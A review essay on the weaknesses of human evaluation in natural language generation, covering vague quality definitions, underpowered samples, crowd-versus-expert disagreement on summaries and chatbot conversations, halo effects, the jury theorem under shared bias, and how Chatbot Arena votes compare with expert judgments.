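*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers with human evaluations, published between 2000 and 2019 at two specialist conferences on text generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality such as fluency. In 279 of them (58%), the paper didn't define the quality. In 311 (65%), it left out the question that raters answered, and in 98 (21%), it didn't even name the quality.

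The researchers then used whatever information each paper gave to work out what its raters had really judged. They found 204 names for what they considered 71 different qualities, and the same name often referred to several of these qualities.

| Name used in papers | Meanings found | One of those meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 | Grammaticality |
| Readability | 10 | Usefulness for a task |
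| Coherence | 8 | Fluency and grammaticality together |
| Naturalness | 6 | Clarity |
| Quality | 5 | Correct content, fluency and grammaticality together |
| Correctness | 4 | Correct form |

Coherence is normally a quality of content, but at least one evaluation measured it by fluency and grammar. If a model is reported to have improved on coherence, readers can't tell from the name whether its ideas or its sentences got better. *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) likewise points out that it is generally unclear which evaluations are comparable.

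Fifty of the questions put to raters also covered two or more qualities at once. For example, a researcher might measure fluency by asking how grammatical and readable a text is. Raters who find the text readable but ungrammatical have to decide which quality matters more, and they may decide differently.

The count of 15 meanings for fluency is less certain than it looks. When nine of the researchers separately coded the same ten papers, they agreed little on which quality the raters had judged, with an alpha of only 0.12. Howcroft and colleagues attribute this partly to unclear papers and partly to their own rule that one name could receive several meanings. They revised their guidelines again before the final round, in which each paper still took 25 to 30 minutes to code. Other readers might still group the meanings differently.

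### Small samples and missing details

Gehrmann and colleagues, who brought together two decades of such criticism, take many of their figures on study design from a 2021 review by van der Lee and colleagues. The median evaluation in that review covered 100 texts, and 39% of papers used one to five raters. Only 23% reported a statistical test, and 13% stated a hypothesis.

A hundred texts is often too few. Researchers can calculate how many they need with a power analysis, which estimates the sample that would give a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For a comparison of two models, a standard formula is

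n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where n is the number of ratings per model, s is the standard deviation of the ratings, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two constants allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. The crowd's coherence ratings in Karpinska and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of about 1. With s = 1, detecting a gap of 0.2 on a five-point scale takes 392 ratings per model. A study with 100 ratings per model would miss that gap about 70% of the time. The formula also assumes that the ratings are independent, so a study in which a few workers do most of the rating needs even more.

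As models improve, the differences between them often shrink, so evaluations need larger samples to detect them. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a one-point difference between translation systems on a 100-point scale would take 10,000 perfect judgments.

Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns and other open-ended text. Of these papers, 32 didn't report worker qualifications, 35 didn't report pay, and 14 didn't report the number of raters. All the texts were in English, but only 11 papers mentioned a language test or a restriction to English-speaking countries. Only one reported how long workers actually spent on the task. Readers need these details to interpret the results, because Karpinska and colleagues found in their own experiments that scores changed with where workers were located and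 how quickly they worked.

In the surveyed papers, workers most often judged fluency or grammar (19 papers), followed by overall "quality" (12), relevance (10) and coherence (9). In 19 of the 24 papers with a five-point scale, only the two ends had labels, so workers had to decide for themselves what a 2, 3 or 4 meant.

### Trying to repeat published evaluations

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for published evaluations they could rerun, but could consider only 13% of the papers for reproduction. Missing details were a large part of the problem. Reiter (2023) wrote in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*, a blog post about the project, that most authors were unable or unwilling to provide detailed information when asked.

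The group also found flaws in all but one of the experiments it selected. This is more worrying than the 13% figure, which is the share of evaluations the researchers could attempt to repeat and doesn't measure how many would have given a different result.

Other teams have since rerun evaluations in a series of shared tasks. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note that identical experiments can give different results because the texts or raters differ, as well as because of poor practice, so a disagreement between two runs doesn't necessarily mean the original study was at fault. The raters differed, for example, when Karpinska and colleagues ran the same task three times on different days, because they used new workers each time.

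### Reporting in recent papers

The latest large survey suggests that reporting has improved only a little. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started with 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025 in five series of computational linguistics conferences. They used language models to find those that studied long-form text generation and included human evaluation. Five people then read 284 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, and checked each for 20 details that matter for repeating an evaluation. Since not all the details apply to every study, Mei and colleagues expected most papers to report 15 or 16, but more than half reported seven or fewer.

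Three of the details also appear in Karpinska and colleagues' survey:

| Detail reported | 45 papers, 2018–2020 | 284 papers, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 87% | 85% |
| Number of raters | 69% | 77% |
| Pay | 22% | 29% |

The comparison is rough, because the older survey covered only studies run on Mechanical Turk, while the newer one included studies in which students, experts or the papers' own authors rated the text.

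Of the 284 papers, 52% included the raters' guidelines, 52% gave a reason for choosing the qualities rated, and 46% reported the agreement between raters. Only about 10% gave a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

These figures may make the papers look better than they were, since Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information about a detail, however thin. The coding was also imperfect. Only one person coded each paper, with spot checks on 105 of them. In a test on five papers, the three junior coders matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Clear reporting is evidently hard even for people who study it, since Mei and colleagues offer a sample paragraph about their own study as a model, but its agreement figures differ from those in their methods section.

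Their counts also show that human evaluation is becoming less common in research on long-form generation. Adding up the conferences for each year gives these totals:

| Year | Long-form generation papers | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

At the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) alone, the share of papers using human evaluation fell from 66% in 2023 (192 of 289 papers) to 44% in 2025 (351 of 806). The number of papers using it nearly doubled, but the number without it grew much faster. The totals are rough because they depend on screening by language models. People checked 356 of the papers that the models had selected and found that 72 didn't belong.

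Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found a similar decline over a longer period. They used language models to extract details from 3,334 papers on text generation, including translation. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of papers that used human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. The share that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

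Papers that used a language model as a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as other papers, after adjustment for year, task and conference. This is some evidence that models are not replacing human raters, but it doesn't rule out replacement, because researchers who care most about evaluation may use both methods while others drop human raters.

Researchers now also use human ratings to check these automated judges. Of 433 papers that used both, 254 compared them directly. If the human raters responded mainly to form, a model that agrees with them may have the same fault.

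More encouragingly, Yang and colleagues found that researchers now ask raters about fluency less often in dialogue and summarization. In summarization, they increasingly ask about omissions and factual accuracy.

### Reporting standards

Howcroft and colleagues published a minimum list of what researchers should report, including a definition of each quality being rated and the exact instructions to raters. Shimorina and Belz drew on that work for a standard form, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), which uses multiple-choice questions where possible so that readers can compare studies.

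Conferences have adopted some of these ideas. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) examined the author checklists for ACL and for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Both include items on the raters' instructions and pay, but none on whether an evaluation measures the ability it is supposed to measure, so a paper can satisfy the checklist and still use a vague question. Mei and colleagues add that authors fill in such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely verify the answers.

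Gehrmann and colleagues think advice has so little effect partly because careful evaluation competes with the pressure to publish new models. They checked 66 papers against 29 points related to their own recommendations and found that authors followed them 27% of the time on average.

### How a vague question favors form

If a researcher asks only about a text's "quality", each rater has to decide what to look at. Clark and colleagues argued that fluency is the easiest quality to assess, so a hurried worker will probably choose that. On this account, raters judge form partly because researchers didn't tell them to judge anything else.

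The surveys make this explanation plausible but don't test it. Gehrmann and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Gillick and Liu's 2010 study of summaries. Mechanical Turk workers were better at measuring language quality than content or overall quality, and their overall scores followed language quality much more closely than experts' scores did. Goyal and colleagues later found a similar but smaller tendency when workers rated summaries whose errors they had already marked.

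These results show that crowd workers weigh form heavily in overall ratings, but they do not show that a better definition would change this. To test that directly, researchers could ask similar workers a vague question and a precise one about the same texts, keeping everything else the same.

Studies that defined their terms suggest that definitions help only to a limited extent. In Karpinska and colleagues' study, teachers distinguished human stories from GPT-2's better than the separate crowds did, although both groups used the same short definitions. In Hosking and colleagues' study, workers misjudged factuality despite explicit instructions. The choice and preparation of raters therefore matter even when the question is clear, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' view.

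Asking evaluators to rate each quality in a separate task may help more than defining the qualities. Gehrmann and colleagues cite two studies in which this made ratings of different qualities less correlated, presumably because evaluators who liked the grammar were less likely to raise the content score too. This costs more because researchers have to run several tasks instead of one.

### Whether poor reporting means poor ratings

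None of these surveys tested whether well-documented studies produced more accurate ratings. Authors may have written good instructions and trained their raters carefully, then cut the description to save space. Half the workers may also have rushed through a task that the paper describes in full. Someone who trusts crowd ratings can therefore accept all the survey figures and still expect most published comparisons between models to be right.

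Differences in method aren't always faults either. A researcher testing a booking assistant may have good reason to define fluency differently from one testing a story generator, and Mei and colleagues agree that studies with different aims should have different designs. Disagreement between raters can also be legitimate. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a review of ten years of agreement figures, in which Amidei and colleagues found that almost all studies failed the usual tests of reliability. Amidei and colleagues argued that researchers can't and shouldn't eliminate much of this variation, because judging text is partly subjective.

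This defense is less convincing given the evidence about how researchers ran their studies. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation of language research on Mechanical Turk, which found flawed, vague or insufficient instructions in 28% of studies and technical problems in about 25%. Belz and colleagues found flaws in nearly every experiment they selected, even though they had set aside most papers as unsuitable for reproduction. A flawed experiment can still identify the better model when the difference is large, but when two models are close, a vague question or a few careless raters can determine which one scores higher.

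## Human ratings of summaries and dialogue under scrutiny

Several teams have tested human ratings by having different people rate the same summaries or by trying several rating methods on the same chatbots. Summaries are hard to evaluate because raters have to read the source to judge a summary's content, but can judge how well it reads without the source.

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, estimated that a careful judge needs about 25 minutes to skim ten news articles and another five to assess each 100-word summary of them. At that rate, one judge would need 17.5 hours to compare two systems on 30 topics. A rater who skips the articles saves most of that time and can still fill in every score. In a study by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, workers rated systems in much the same way whether or not they saw the article.

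### The readable baseline

At the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, an evaluation of summarization systems, experts scored 100-word summaries of ten articles from 1 to 10 for language quality and overall quality. Gillick and Liu had Mechanical Turk workers score summaries from eight of the systems on the same two qualities and on content. Two workers rated each summary, for $0.07 each, and saw two reference texts instead of the ten articles. The researchers rejected nearly 30% of the work because workers had finished in under 25 seconds. Paying $0.10 produced worse work, perhaps because it attracted people who cared more about the money.

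One of the eight systems was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article until it reached 100 words. These sentences read well because a journalist had written them to go together, but the baseline ignored the other nine articles.

| Scores for the baseline | Language quality | Content | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.70 (1st of 8) | not asked | 3.64 (6th) |
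| Crowd workers | 7.78 (1st) | 6.56 (4th) | 7.06 (1st) |

The crowd ranked the baseline fourth for content but first overall. Gillick and Liu conclude that readability either matters more to amateurs or is easier for them to identify. Few of the differences in the crowd's content scores were statistically significant, so the baseline's fourth-place content ranking is uncertain.

For the other seven systems, the crowd and the experts nearly agreed. Their average overall scores correlate at 0.98, and only two closely matched systems swap places. Adding the baseline lowers the correlation to 0.66. The crowd's averages were therefore a good guide when the more readable systems were also the more informative ones, but they failed on the baseline, whose readability did not match its content.

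Individual scores were much noisier than these averages. Two workers who rated the overall quality of the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. Differences between workers accounted for 44% of the variation in overall scores, and differences between systems for only 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%. The conference had received 226 pairs of identical summaries, and the same expert gave both copies the same overall score only 53% of the time.

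The workers' job was also harder because, unlike the experts, they had only the reference texts to judge content by. Gillick and Liu noted that nobody had studied how leaving out the source affects the scores. They suggested giving crowd workers a task that isolates content, such as checking which facts a summary contains. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) later proposed a version of that method for crowds.

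### Unchecked facts and disputed importance

Raters can't be expected to report factual errors if nobody asks about them. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues observed that when researchers did collect human ratings of summaries, they usually asked about relevance and fluency. The team read 200 machine-written summaries and found factual errors in 60 of them. One article praised a teacher, Brady Olson, for tackling a 16-year-old gunman, but its summary said that Olson had opened fire. The summary is fluent and covers the main event, so it could score well on both fluency and relevance.

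Relevance has a different problem, because readers disagree about what is important. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to summarize each of 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences. At least three of the five people agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per article. When the researchers gave people three questions that the summary should answer, the average rose to 1.4. Low agreement on relevance may therefore mean that the raters had no shared purpose, even if they all read carefully.

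### Crowds and experts on the same summaries

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) is the largest direct comparison of crowd and expert ratings from the period. Sixteen systems summarized 100 news articles, and five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts rated each summary. Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. Both groups saw the source article and followed the same instructions. They scored coherence, consistency (agreement with the article, or faithfulness), fluency and relevance from 1 to 5.

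The crowd workers had good records (at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate) and agreed with one another moderately, with an alpha of 0.49, slightly higher than the experts' initial 0.41. The experts then reviewed their largest disagreements while looking at each other's scores, which raised their alpha to 0.71. The higher figure is partly a result of that procedure, although the researchers urged the experts to stay critical.

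Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group and found a correlation close to zero between the crowd workers and the experts. The workers agreed with each other at least as much as the experts had at first, but they were judging something different from what the experts judged.

Fabbri and colleagues didn't break down that correlation by quality. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, later calculated alpha for each quality. The experts agreed most on consistency (0.80), then fluency (0.59), and least on relevance (0.40). The crowd's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 for every quality. Between the two groups, alpha was never above 0.25, and it was highest for relevance.

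This result doesn't fit the simple idea that crowds judge form well and content badly, since relevance is about content and fluency is about form. One reason may be that fluency varied little. The experts gave most systems an average above 4.6 for both fluency and consistency, while relevance varied more. The crowd also scored good summaries lower than the experts did, and alpha counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. But the original correlation, which ignores such differences, was still near zero. Even on relevance, experts ranked the systems much more alike than crowd workers did, according to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025).

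The table gives each group's average scores for three summaries of one article, to show what the two groups responded to. In the article, a guard at Buckingham Palace slips on a manhole cover while a tourist films.

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
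| Says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Accurate, but says "caught on camera camera camera" | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts lowered the score that matched each fault. The crowd barely marked down the absurd claim about the manhole cover, but gave the repetitive summary lower scores on every measure, including agreement with the article. Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their point, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

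Some researchers responded by avoiding crowds. For *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), a study of product review summaries, researchers hired three master's students, citing Gillick and Liu and *SummEval* as reasons. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that most new collections of human ratings for summaries still relied on crowds because they are quick. It also cites a 2022 finding that only 7 of 71 papers described any quality control.

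### Rating a conversation

When raters judge a chatbot, the source they have to remember is the conversation. Researchers can ask for a rating after every reply (per turn) or once at the end (per conversation). They can also ask raters to compare two possible replies or two whole conversations.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried these methods on BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. They compared it with three similar models: a version without a minimum reply length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit posts but not dialogue datasets. Crowd workers chatted with the bots for six turns each, or read finished conversations. The table shows how often BlenderBot won on seeming more human. For the two rating methods, the researchers calculated a win rate from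 the scores.

| BlenderBot against | Choosing between replies | Choosing between conversations | Rating each reply | Rating the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version without dialogue training | 93% | 54% | 62% | 73% |
| Version with shorter replies | 79% | 77% | 52% | 59% |
| Smaller version | 54% | 61% | 52% | 66% |

The method mostly affected the size of the win, not which bot won. Smith and colleagues also asked which bot people preferred and which was more interesting, and used a fifth method in which people read conversations that each bot had held with itself. BlenderBot won 44 of the 45 comparisons and nearly tied the other, with 49%. But the size of the win still matters, because 54% is hard to distinguish from no difference with a few hundred ratings. A team that only compared whole conversations could therefore conclude that dialogue training had achieved nothing.

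Part of the gap between 93% and 54% comes from how the researchers counted wins. Workers chose BlenderBot's replies 81% of the time. The researchers then dropped the first reply and awarded each conversation to the bot chosen on more of the remaining turns, which raised the figure to 93%. The rest of the gap may come from the workers' role. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious to the person who has just asked the question but easier to miss in a transcript.

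Longer replies did best when workers could see both bots side by side, and workers explained their choices with words such as "information" and "detailed". None of the three questions asked whether the extra information was correct.

### Why an engaging reply can be inconsistent

Suppose a user mentions a new puppy, and the chatbot answers that it has never owned a pet. Four turns later, the user complains about early walks. The chatbot could reply "That sounds tiring" or "Tell me about it, my old beagle gets me up at five!" The second reply is warmer, more specific and more like something a person would write, so a rater who has to pick the more engaging or humanlike reply will probably choose it. It also contradicts what the chatbot said earlier, but the rater wasn't asked to judge consistency.

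Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, surveyed 20 papers on chatbots and found that 16 showed raters excerpts from conversations between people, with only the last reply written by the chatbot. Raters can't catch a chatbot contradicting itself when they see only one of its replies. People talked to the chatbot before rating it in only two of the papers.

Final ratings of whole conversations have a related weakness. Smith and colleagues found that workers' ratings of later replies predicted their final score better than their ratings of earlier replies. This suggests that raters judge partly by what they remember best, so an early mistake may count for little. Comparing whole conversations doesn't necessarily help, since pairwise preferences on consistency hardly separated the chatbots in a study by Finch and colleagues. They still considered a final rating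 perhaps the most economical way to measure overall quality, but doubted that it could measure separate qualities.

Raters do sometimes notice contradictions. Workers in Smith and colleagues' study mentioned them when explaining why they preferred BlenderBot to the version without dialogue training. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Finch and Choi, in their survey, planted contradictions to see how often raters would forgive them.

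Dialogue researchers also disagree about what to ask evaluators. Finch and Choi counted 21 differently worded criteria, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Fluency was the most common, in 9 of the 16 papers that named their criteria, while consistency and relevance appeared in 3 each. One paper defined consistency as whether a reply was fluent and grammatical, so a chatbot could contradict itself in every turn and still score perfectly. The 9 papers that measured fluency used 4 different scales. After merging overlapping criteria and dropping those that suited only some chatbots, Finch and Choi were left with 8.

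### One impression, several scores

Asking raters to score consistency separately helps only if they can judge it apart from a text's other qualities. A rater may instead base every score on a general opinion of the text, which psychologists call a halo effect. The crowd's scores for the "camera camera camera" summary look like an example.

Gillick and Liu's published system averages show the effect. The crowd's scores for overall quality and language quality correlate at 0.95, while the experts' correlate at only 0.14. The baseline accounts for some of that gap, but without it the correlations are still 0.98 for the crowd and 0.50 for the experts. Overall quality should include language quality to some extent, so the crowd's correlations need to be compared with the experts'. The crowd's scores for language and content, which should be more independent of each other, correlate at 0.68.

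ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with reference texts, provides less direct evidence. Kryściński and colleagues had ordinary English speakers rate summaries on the same four qualities as in *SummEval*. The rank correlation between ROUGE and these ratings was 0.25 to 0.31 for every quality. With the expert ratings in *SummEval*, the most basic version of ROUGE had correlations of 0.25 for coherence, 0.41 for relevance and 0.53 for consistency. The two studies used different summaries, but the similar correlations for ordinary raters are what one would expect if each rater based all four scores on a single opinion.

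In dialogue, Smith and colleagues found that BlenderBot's win rate varied little with the question when workers chose between replies. Against the version without dialogue training, BlenderBot won 80% of choices on preference, 81% on humanness and 71% on interest. Workers separated the qualities better when they rated one bot and saw all three questions together, calling 70% of BlenderBot's replies humanlike but only 44% interesting. Seeing the questions together may have reminded workers that they were different. Gehrmann and colleagues, however, cite evidence for asking each question in a separate task. Smith and colleagues' two formats also differed in other ways, so their result doesn't show which arrangement is better.

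Ratings of different qualities can also correlate because the qualities themselves are related. Finch and Choi examined 100 conversations that Alexa users had rated from 1 to 5 for overall quality, 20 at each score. One of them then rated the same conversations on overall quality and seven other qualities. The conversations this rater considered worst overall averaged 5.00 for grammar and 1.94 for relevance, while the best averaged 4.33 for relevance.

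That pattern could be a halo effect, since the same person gave both scores. The users' ratings are a better test. The author's relevance scores averaged 2.20 for the conversations that users rated worst and 3.30 for those they rated best. Grammar scores hardly changed (4.85 and 4.80), because the team had curated the chatbot's responses by hand and nearly all were grammatical. With form almost constant, untrained users apparently responded to whether the chatbot stayed on topic. They still disagreed with the author about most individual conversations (a kappa of 0.13), and Finch and Choi suspect that an outsider can't reliably tell how a conversation felt to the person in it.

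### Ratings of newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find poor crowd ratings of summaries, but one also shows that carefully selected workers can judge them well.

Crowd workers did poorly in *Real-World Summarization*, where they checked short, promotional descriptions of hotels that a language model had written from longer ones. Each worker's batch contained two hidden checks, one of which was a claim that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the 124 workers passed. The researchers' colleagues reviewed a sample of 60 marked errors and found that 32 weren't errors. The problem was worse with longer source texts, and the researchers suspect that workers marked any claim they couldn't quickly find. These workers marked too many claims as unfaithful, whereas the crowd in *SummEval* gave the false claim about the manhole cover a fairly good score. Both mistakes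 are likely when people don't read the source properly. The researchers concluded that crowds aren't suited to tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgments.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used much longer sources, including novels and legal documents, and got far better agreement. It compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. To qualify, a worker rated summaries of 20 documents, and the worker's scores had to correlate with an expert's at 0.65 or more on every quality. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed.

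| Quality | Alpha across five datasets |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Coherence | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Conciseness | 0.70 to 0.76 |

Workers agreed with each other at least as well on content as on form. But the procedure favored high agreement, because the researchers reminded workers of the standards whenever alpha fell below 0.70, excluded those whose ratings drifted too far from the others', and calculated the final values afterward.

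These workers rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. For coherence, they rated the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points higher. Four automatic methods that check claims against outside sources also favored the human summaries on average. Those methods measure factuality rather than faithfulness, but they offer some support for the workers' judgment.

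Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues argue that earlier studies found model-written summaries as good as human ones because overall preferences mix fluency with content. Their own overall rankings don't quite fit this explanation, because they show that an overall judgment doesn't have to follow fluency. The same workers ranked all six summaries of each document from worst to best, and they placed the human summary above each model's between 66% and 90% of the time, even though it scored lower on coherence than two of them. Screening may have selected people who care about content, or scoring informativeness and faithfulness may have reminded workers to consider both when they ranked the summaries.

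For dialogue, Haldar and Hockenmaier reanalyzed human ratings from MT-Bench, a 2023 set of conversations in which two models answer the same question and a follow-up. Individual raters matched the majority 82.7% of the time, but alpha was only 0.48. Because raters only chose the better model or declared a tie, these figures don't show whether the raters disagreed about the facts, the style or how much each should count.

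## The case for using crowd preferences

Raters who choose an answer for its style may not be making a mistake. The reader of a chatbot's reply is often an ordinary user, who may get more from a clear explanation than from a more accurate one they can't follow. Experts may also want something that users don't. In Kumar and colleagues' study of empathy, the people who had asked for support gave ratings too, and on most of the components they rated, the crowd workers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were.

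*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a large-scale application of this view, a public website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. In a conference presentation, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" for a language model. Defenders of crowd preferences accept that single votes are noisy, but expect the errors to cancel out over enough votes.

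### What averaging can and can't correct

Suppose one of two answers is better, and each rater picks it 60% of the time, independently of the others. With three raters, all three pick it 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two pick it 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 raters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

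The jury theorem requires independent errors, and secret voting doesn't guarantee them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, assumptions or circumstances. A shared taste for polished prose would have this effect. If all the raters had exactly the same bias, they would all vote the same way, and a majority vote of 101 raters would be right no more often than a single rater.

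A partly shared bias is more realistic. Suppose that in two thirds of pairs the better answer is also better written, and each rater picks it 80% of the time. In the other third, the worse answer is more polished, and each rater picks the better one only 20% of the time. A single rater is still right 60% of the time overall, but adding raters now helps much less:

| Raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, partly shared bias | Majority right on the misleading third |
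|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% | 10% |
| 9 | 73% | 66% | 2% |
| 25 | 85% | 67% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% | about 0% |

A large crowd that judges text by its form picks the right text in nearly every pair where the text with better form also has better content, and the wrong one in nearly all other pairs. If form and content agree in two thirds of pairs, the crowd's accuracy can't rise above two thirds, however many people vote. In Gillick and Liu's study, the crowd ranked a readable baseline first even though its content wasn't the best.

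The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct. That is true of a question about tax law, but perhaps not of a request for a birthday poem. If a developer only wants to know which poem most people like, voters' shared taste is part of what the votes should measure. Averaging crowd votes is therefore a good way to measure popularity, but it measures accuracy well only if voters' mistakes are mostly unrelated to one another.

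### How many raters give a stable score

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how quickly ratings of chatbot replies stabilize. They took 100 prompts with two replies each and had about nine Prolific workers rate each reply on a slider from 1 to 100. One group read the replies and another heard them in a synthetic voice.

For the readers, the reliability of a single rating was 0.241 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, where r is the reliability of one:

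reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.241, the average of four raters' judgments has a reliability of 0.56. Nine raters reach 0.74, and twenty would reach 0.86. Broukhim and colleagues describe reliability as poor with one rater, moderate with three or four, and close to good with nine.

The formula counts anything raters have in common as signal. Readers gave longer replies higher scores, and averaging more readers would not remove that tendency. More troubling, listeners' averages were at least as reliable as readers', but the two groups preferred the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, although the words were identical. Many of the pairs were close, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner. Still, a stable average evidently depends on whether people read or hear a text as well as on what it says.

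### Crowd workers judging advice

The best early evidence that crowd workers can judge content comes from a practical task. *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) collected 200 requests for advice from Reddit and showed Mechanical Turk workers two replies to each, the one Reddit users had voted highest and one from a language model. Workers chose the more helpful reply without knowing which was which.

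A model whose advice was as helpful as the top human reply would win half the time. None came close:

| Source of the advice | Preferred to the top Reddit reply |
|---|---|
| Second-highest Reddit reply | 41% |
| T5, a Google model trained further on 600,000 pieces of advice | 14.5% |
| GPT-3, without further training | 4.0% |
| Top reply to the most similar old request | 4.0% |
| Template with stock phrases | 2.5% |

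In the authorship study, workers couldn't tell GPT-3's passages from human ones. In this study, workers rejected its advice 96% of the time. One request came from a manager in New Jersey who had to stay on the premises for a whole shift but wasn't allowed to eat in the building. T5 generated a question about whether the manager had a reason for not leaving, which the request had already explained. GPT-3's reply referred to a made-up restaurant. Both replies are fluent, but a reader thinking about the manager's problem can see that they don't help. Models did especially badly on legal questions, even though the workers probably weren't lawyers.

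The two results aren't directly comparable. The human passages in the authorship study were unfiltered, while Reddit users had picked out the best advice. Zellers and colleagues also required a qualification exam, paid at least $15 an hour, gave workers feedback and took the majority of three votes, all for about $400 per model. The 41% for the second-highest reply suggests that workers often shared Reddit users' preferences, but this is agreement between two crowds, and no lawyer was asked whether the winning legal advice was sound.

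In an earlier round of the study, which screened workers more strictly, T5 won only 9.0% of comparisons. The intervals around the two figures overlap, so the difference may be chance, but the researchers suspect that looser screening let in more careless votes. Workers who pick at random give each side about half of the wins, which raises a weak model's score. The researchers expected every model to do worse if five or seven workers judged each pair instead of three.

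### Chatbot Arena votes and expert judgments

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. The company reports more than 82 million votes. Unlike crowd workers, its voters aren't paid per task, so they gain nothing by rushing, and they write the questions themselves, so they know what they wanted. But Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, who may not be typical users.

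The site turns votes into ratings with a statistical model in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one chatbot beats the other:

odds of winning = 10^(rating gap / 400)

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of decisive votes.

To check the votes, the researchers randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced a weaker model. Berkeley graduate students served as the experts and judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

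| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, Arena voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, two experts | 89.4%, 86.9% | 82.5%, 89.4% |
| Voters' agreement with each expert | 72.8%, 77.8% | 73.8%, 83.1% |
| Experts' agreement with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues think these figures confirm that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the disagreement between experts to questions without a single right answer. They think voters agreed less with experts mainly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

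The agreement figures look stronger than they are because GPT-4-Turbo won so often. In the Llama battles, if there were no ties and a voter and the first expert each chose GPT-4-Turbo independently at their own rates, they would agree 74.6% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). They actually agreed 72.8% of the time. For the other three pairings of voters and experts, agreement was about 5 to 12 percentage points above chance. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the experts' agreement with each other was also only about 4 points above chance.

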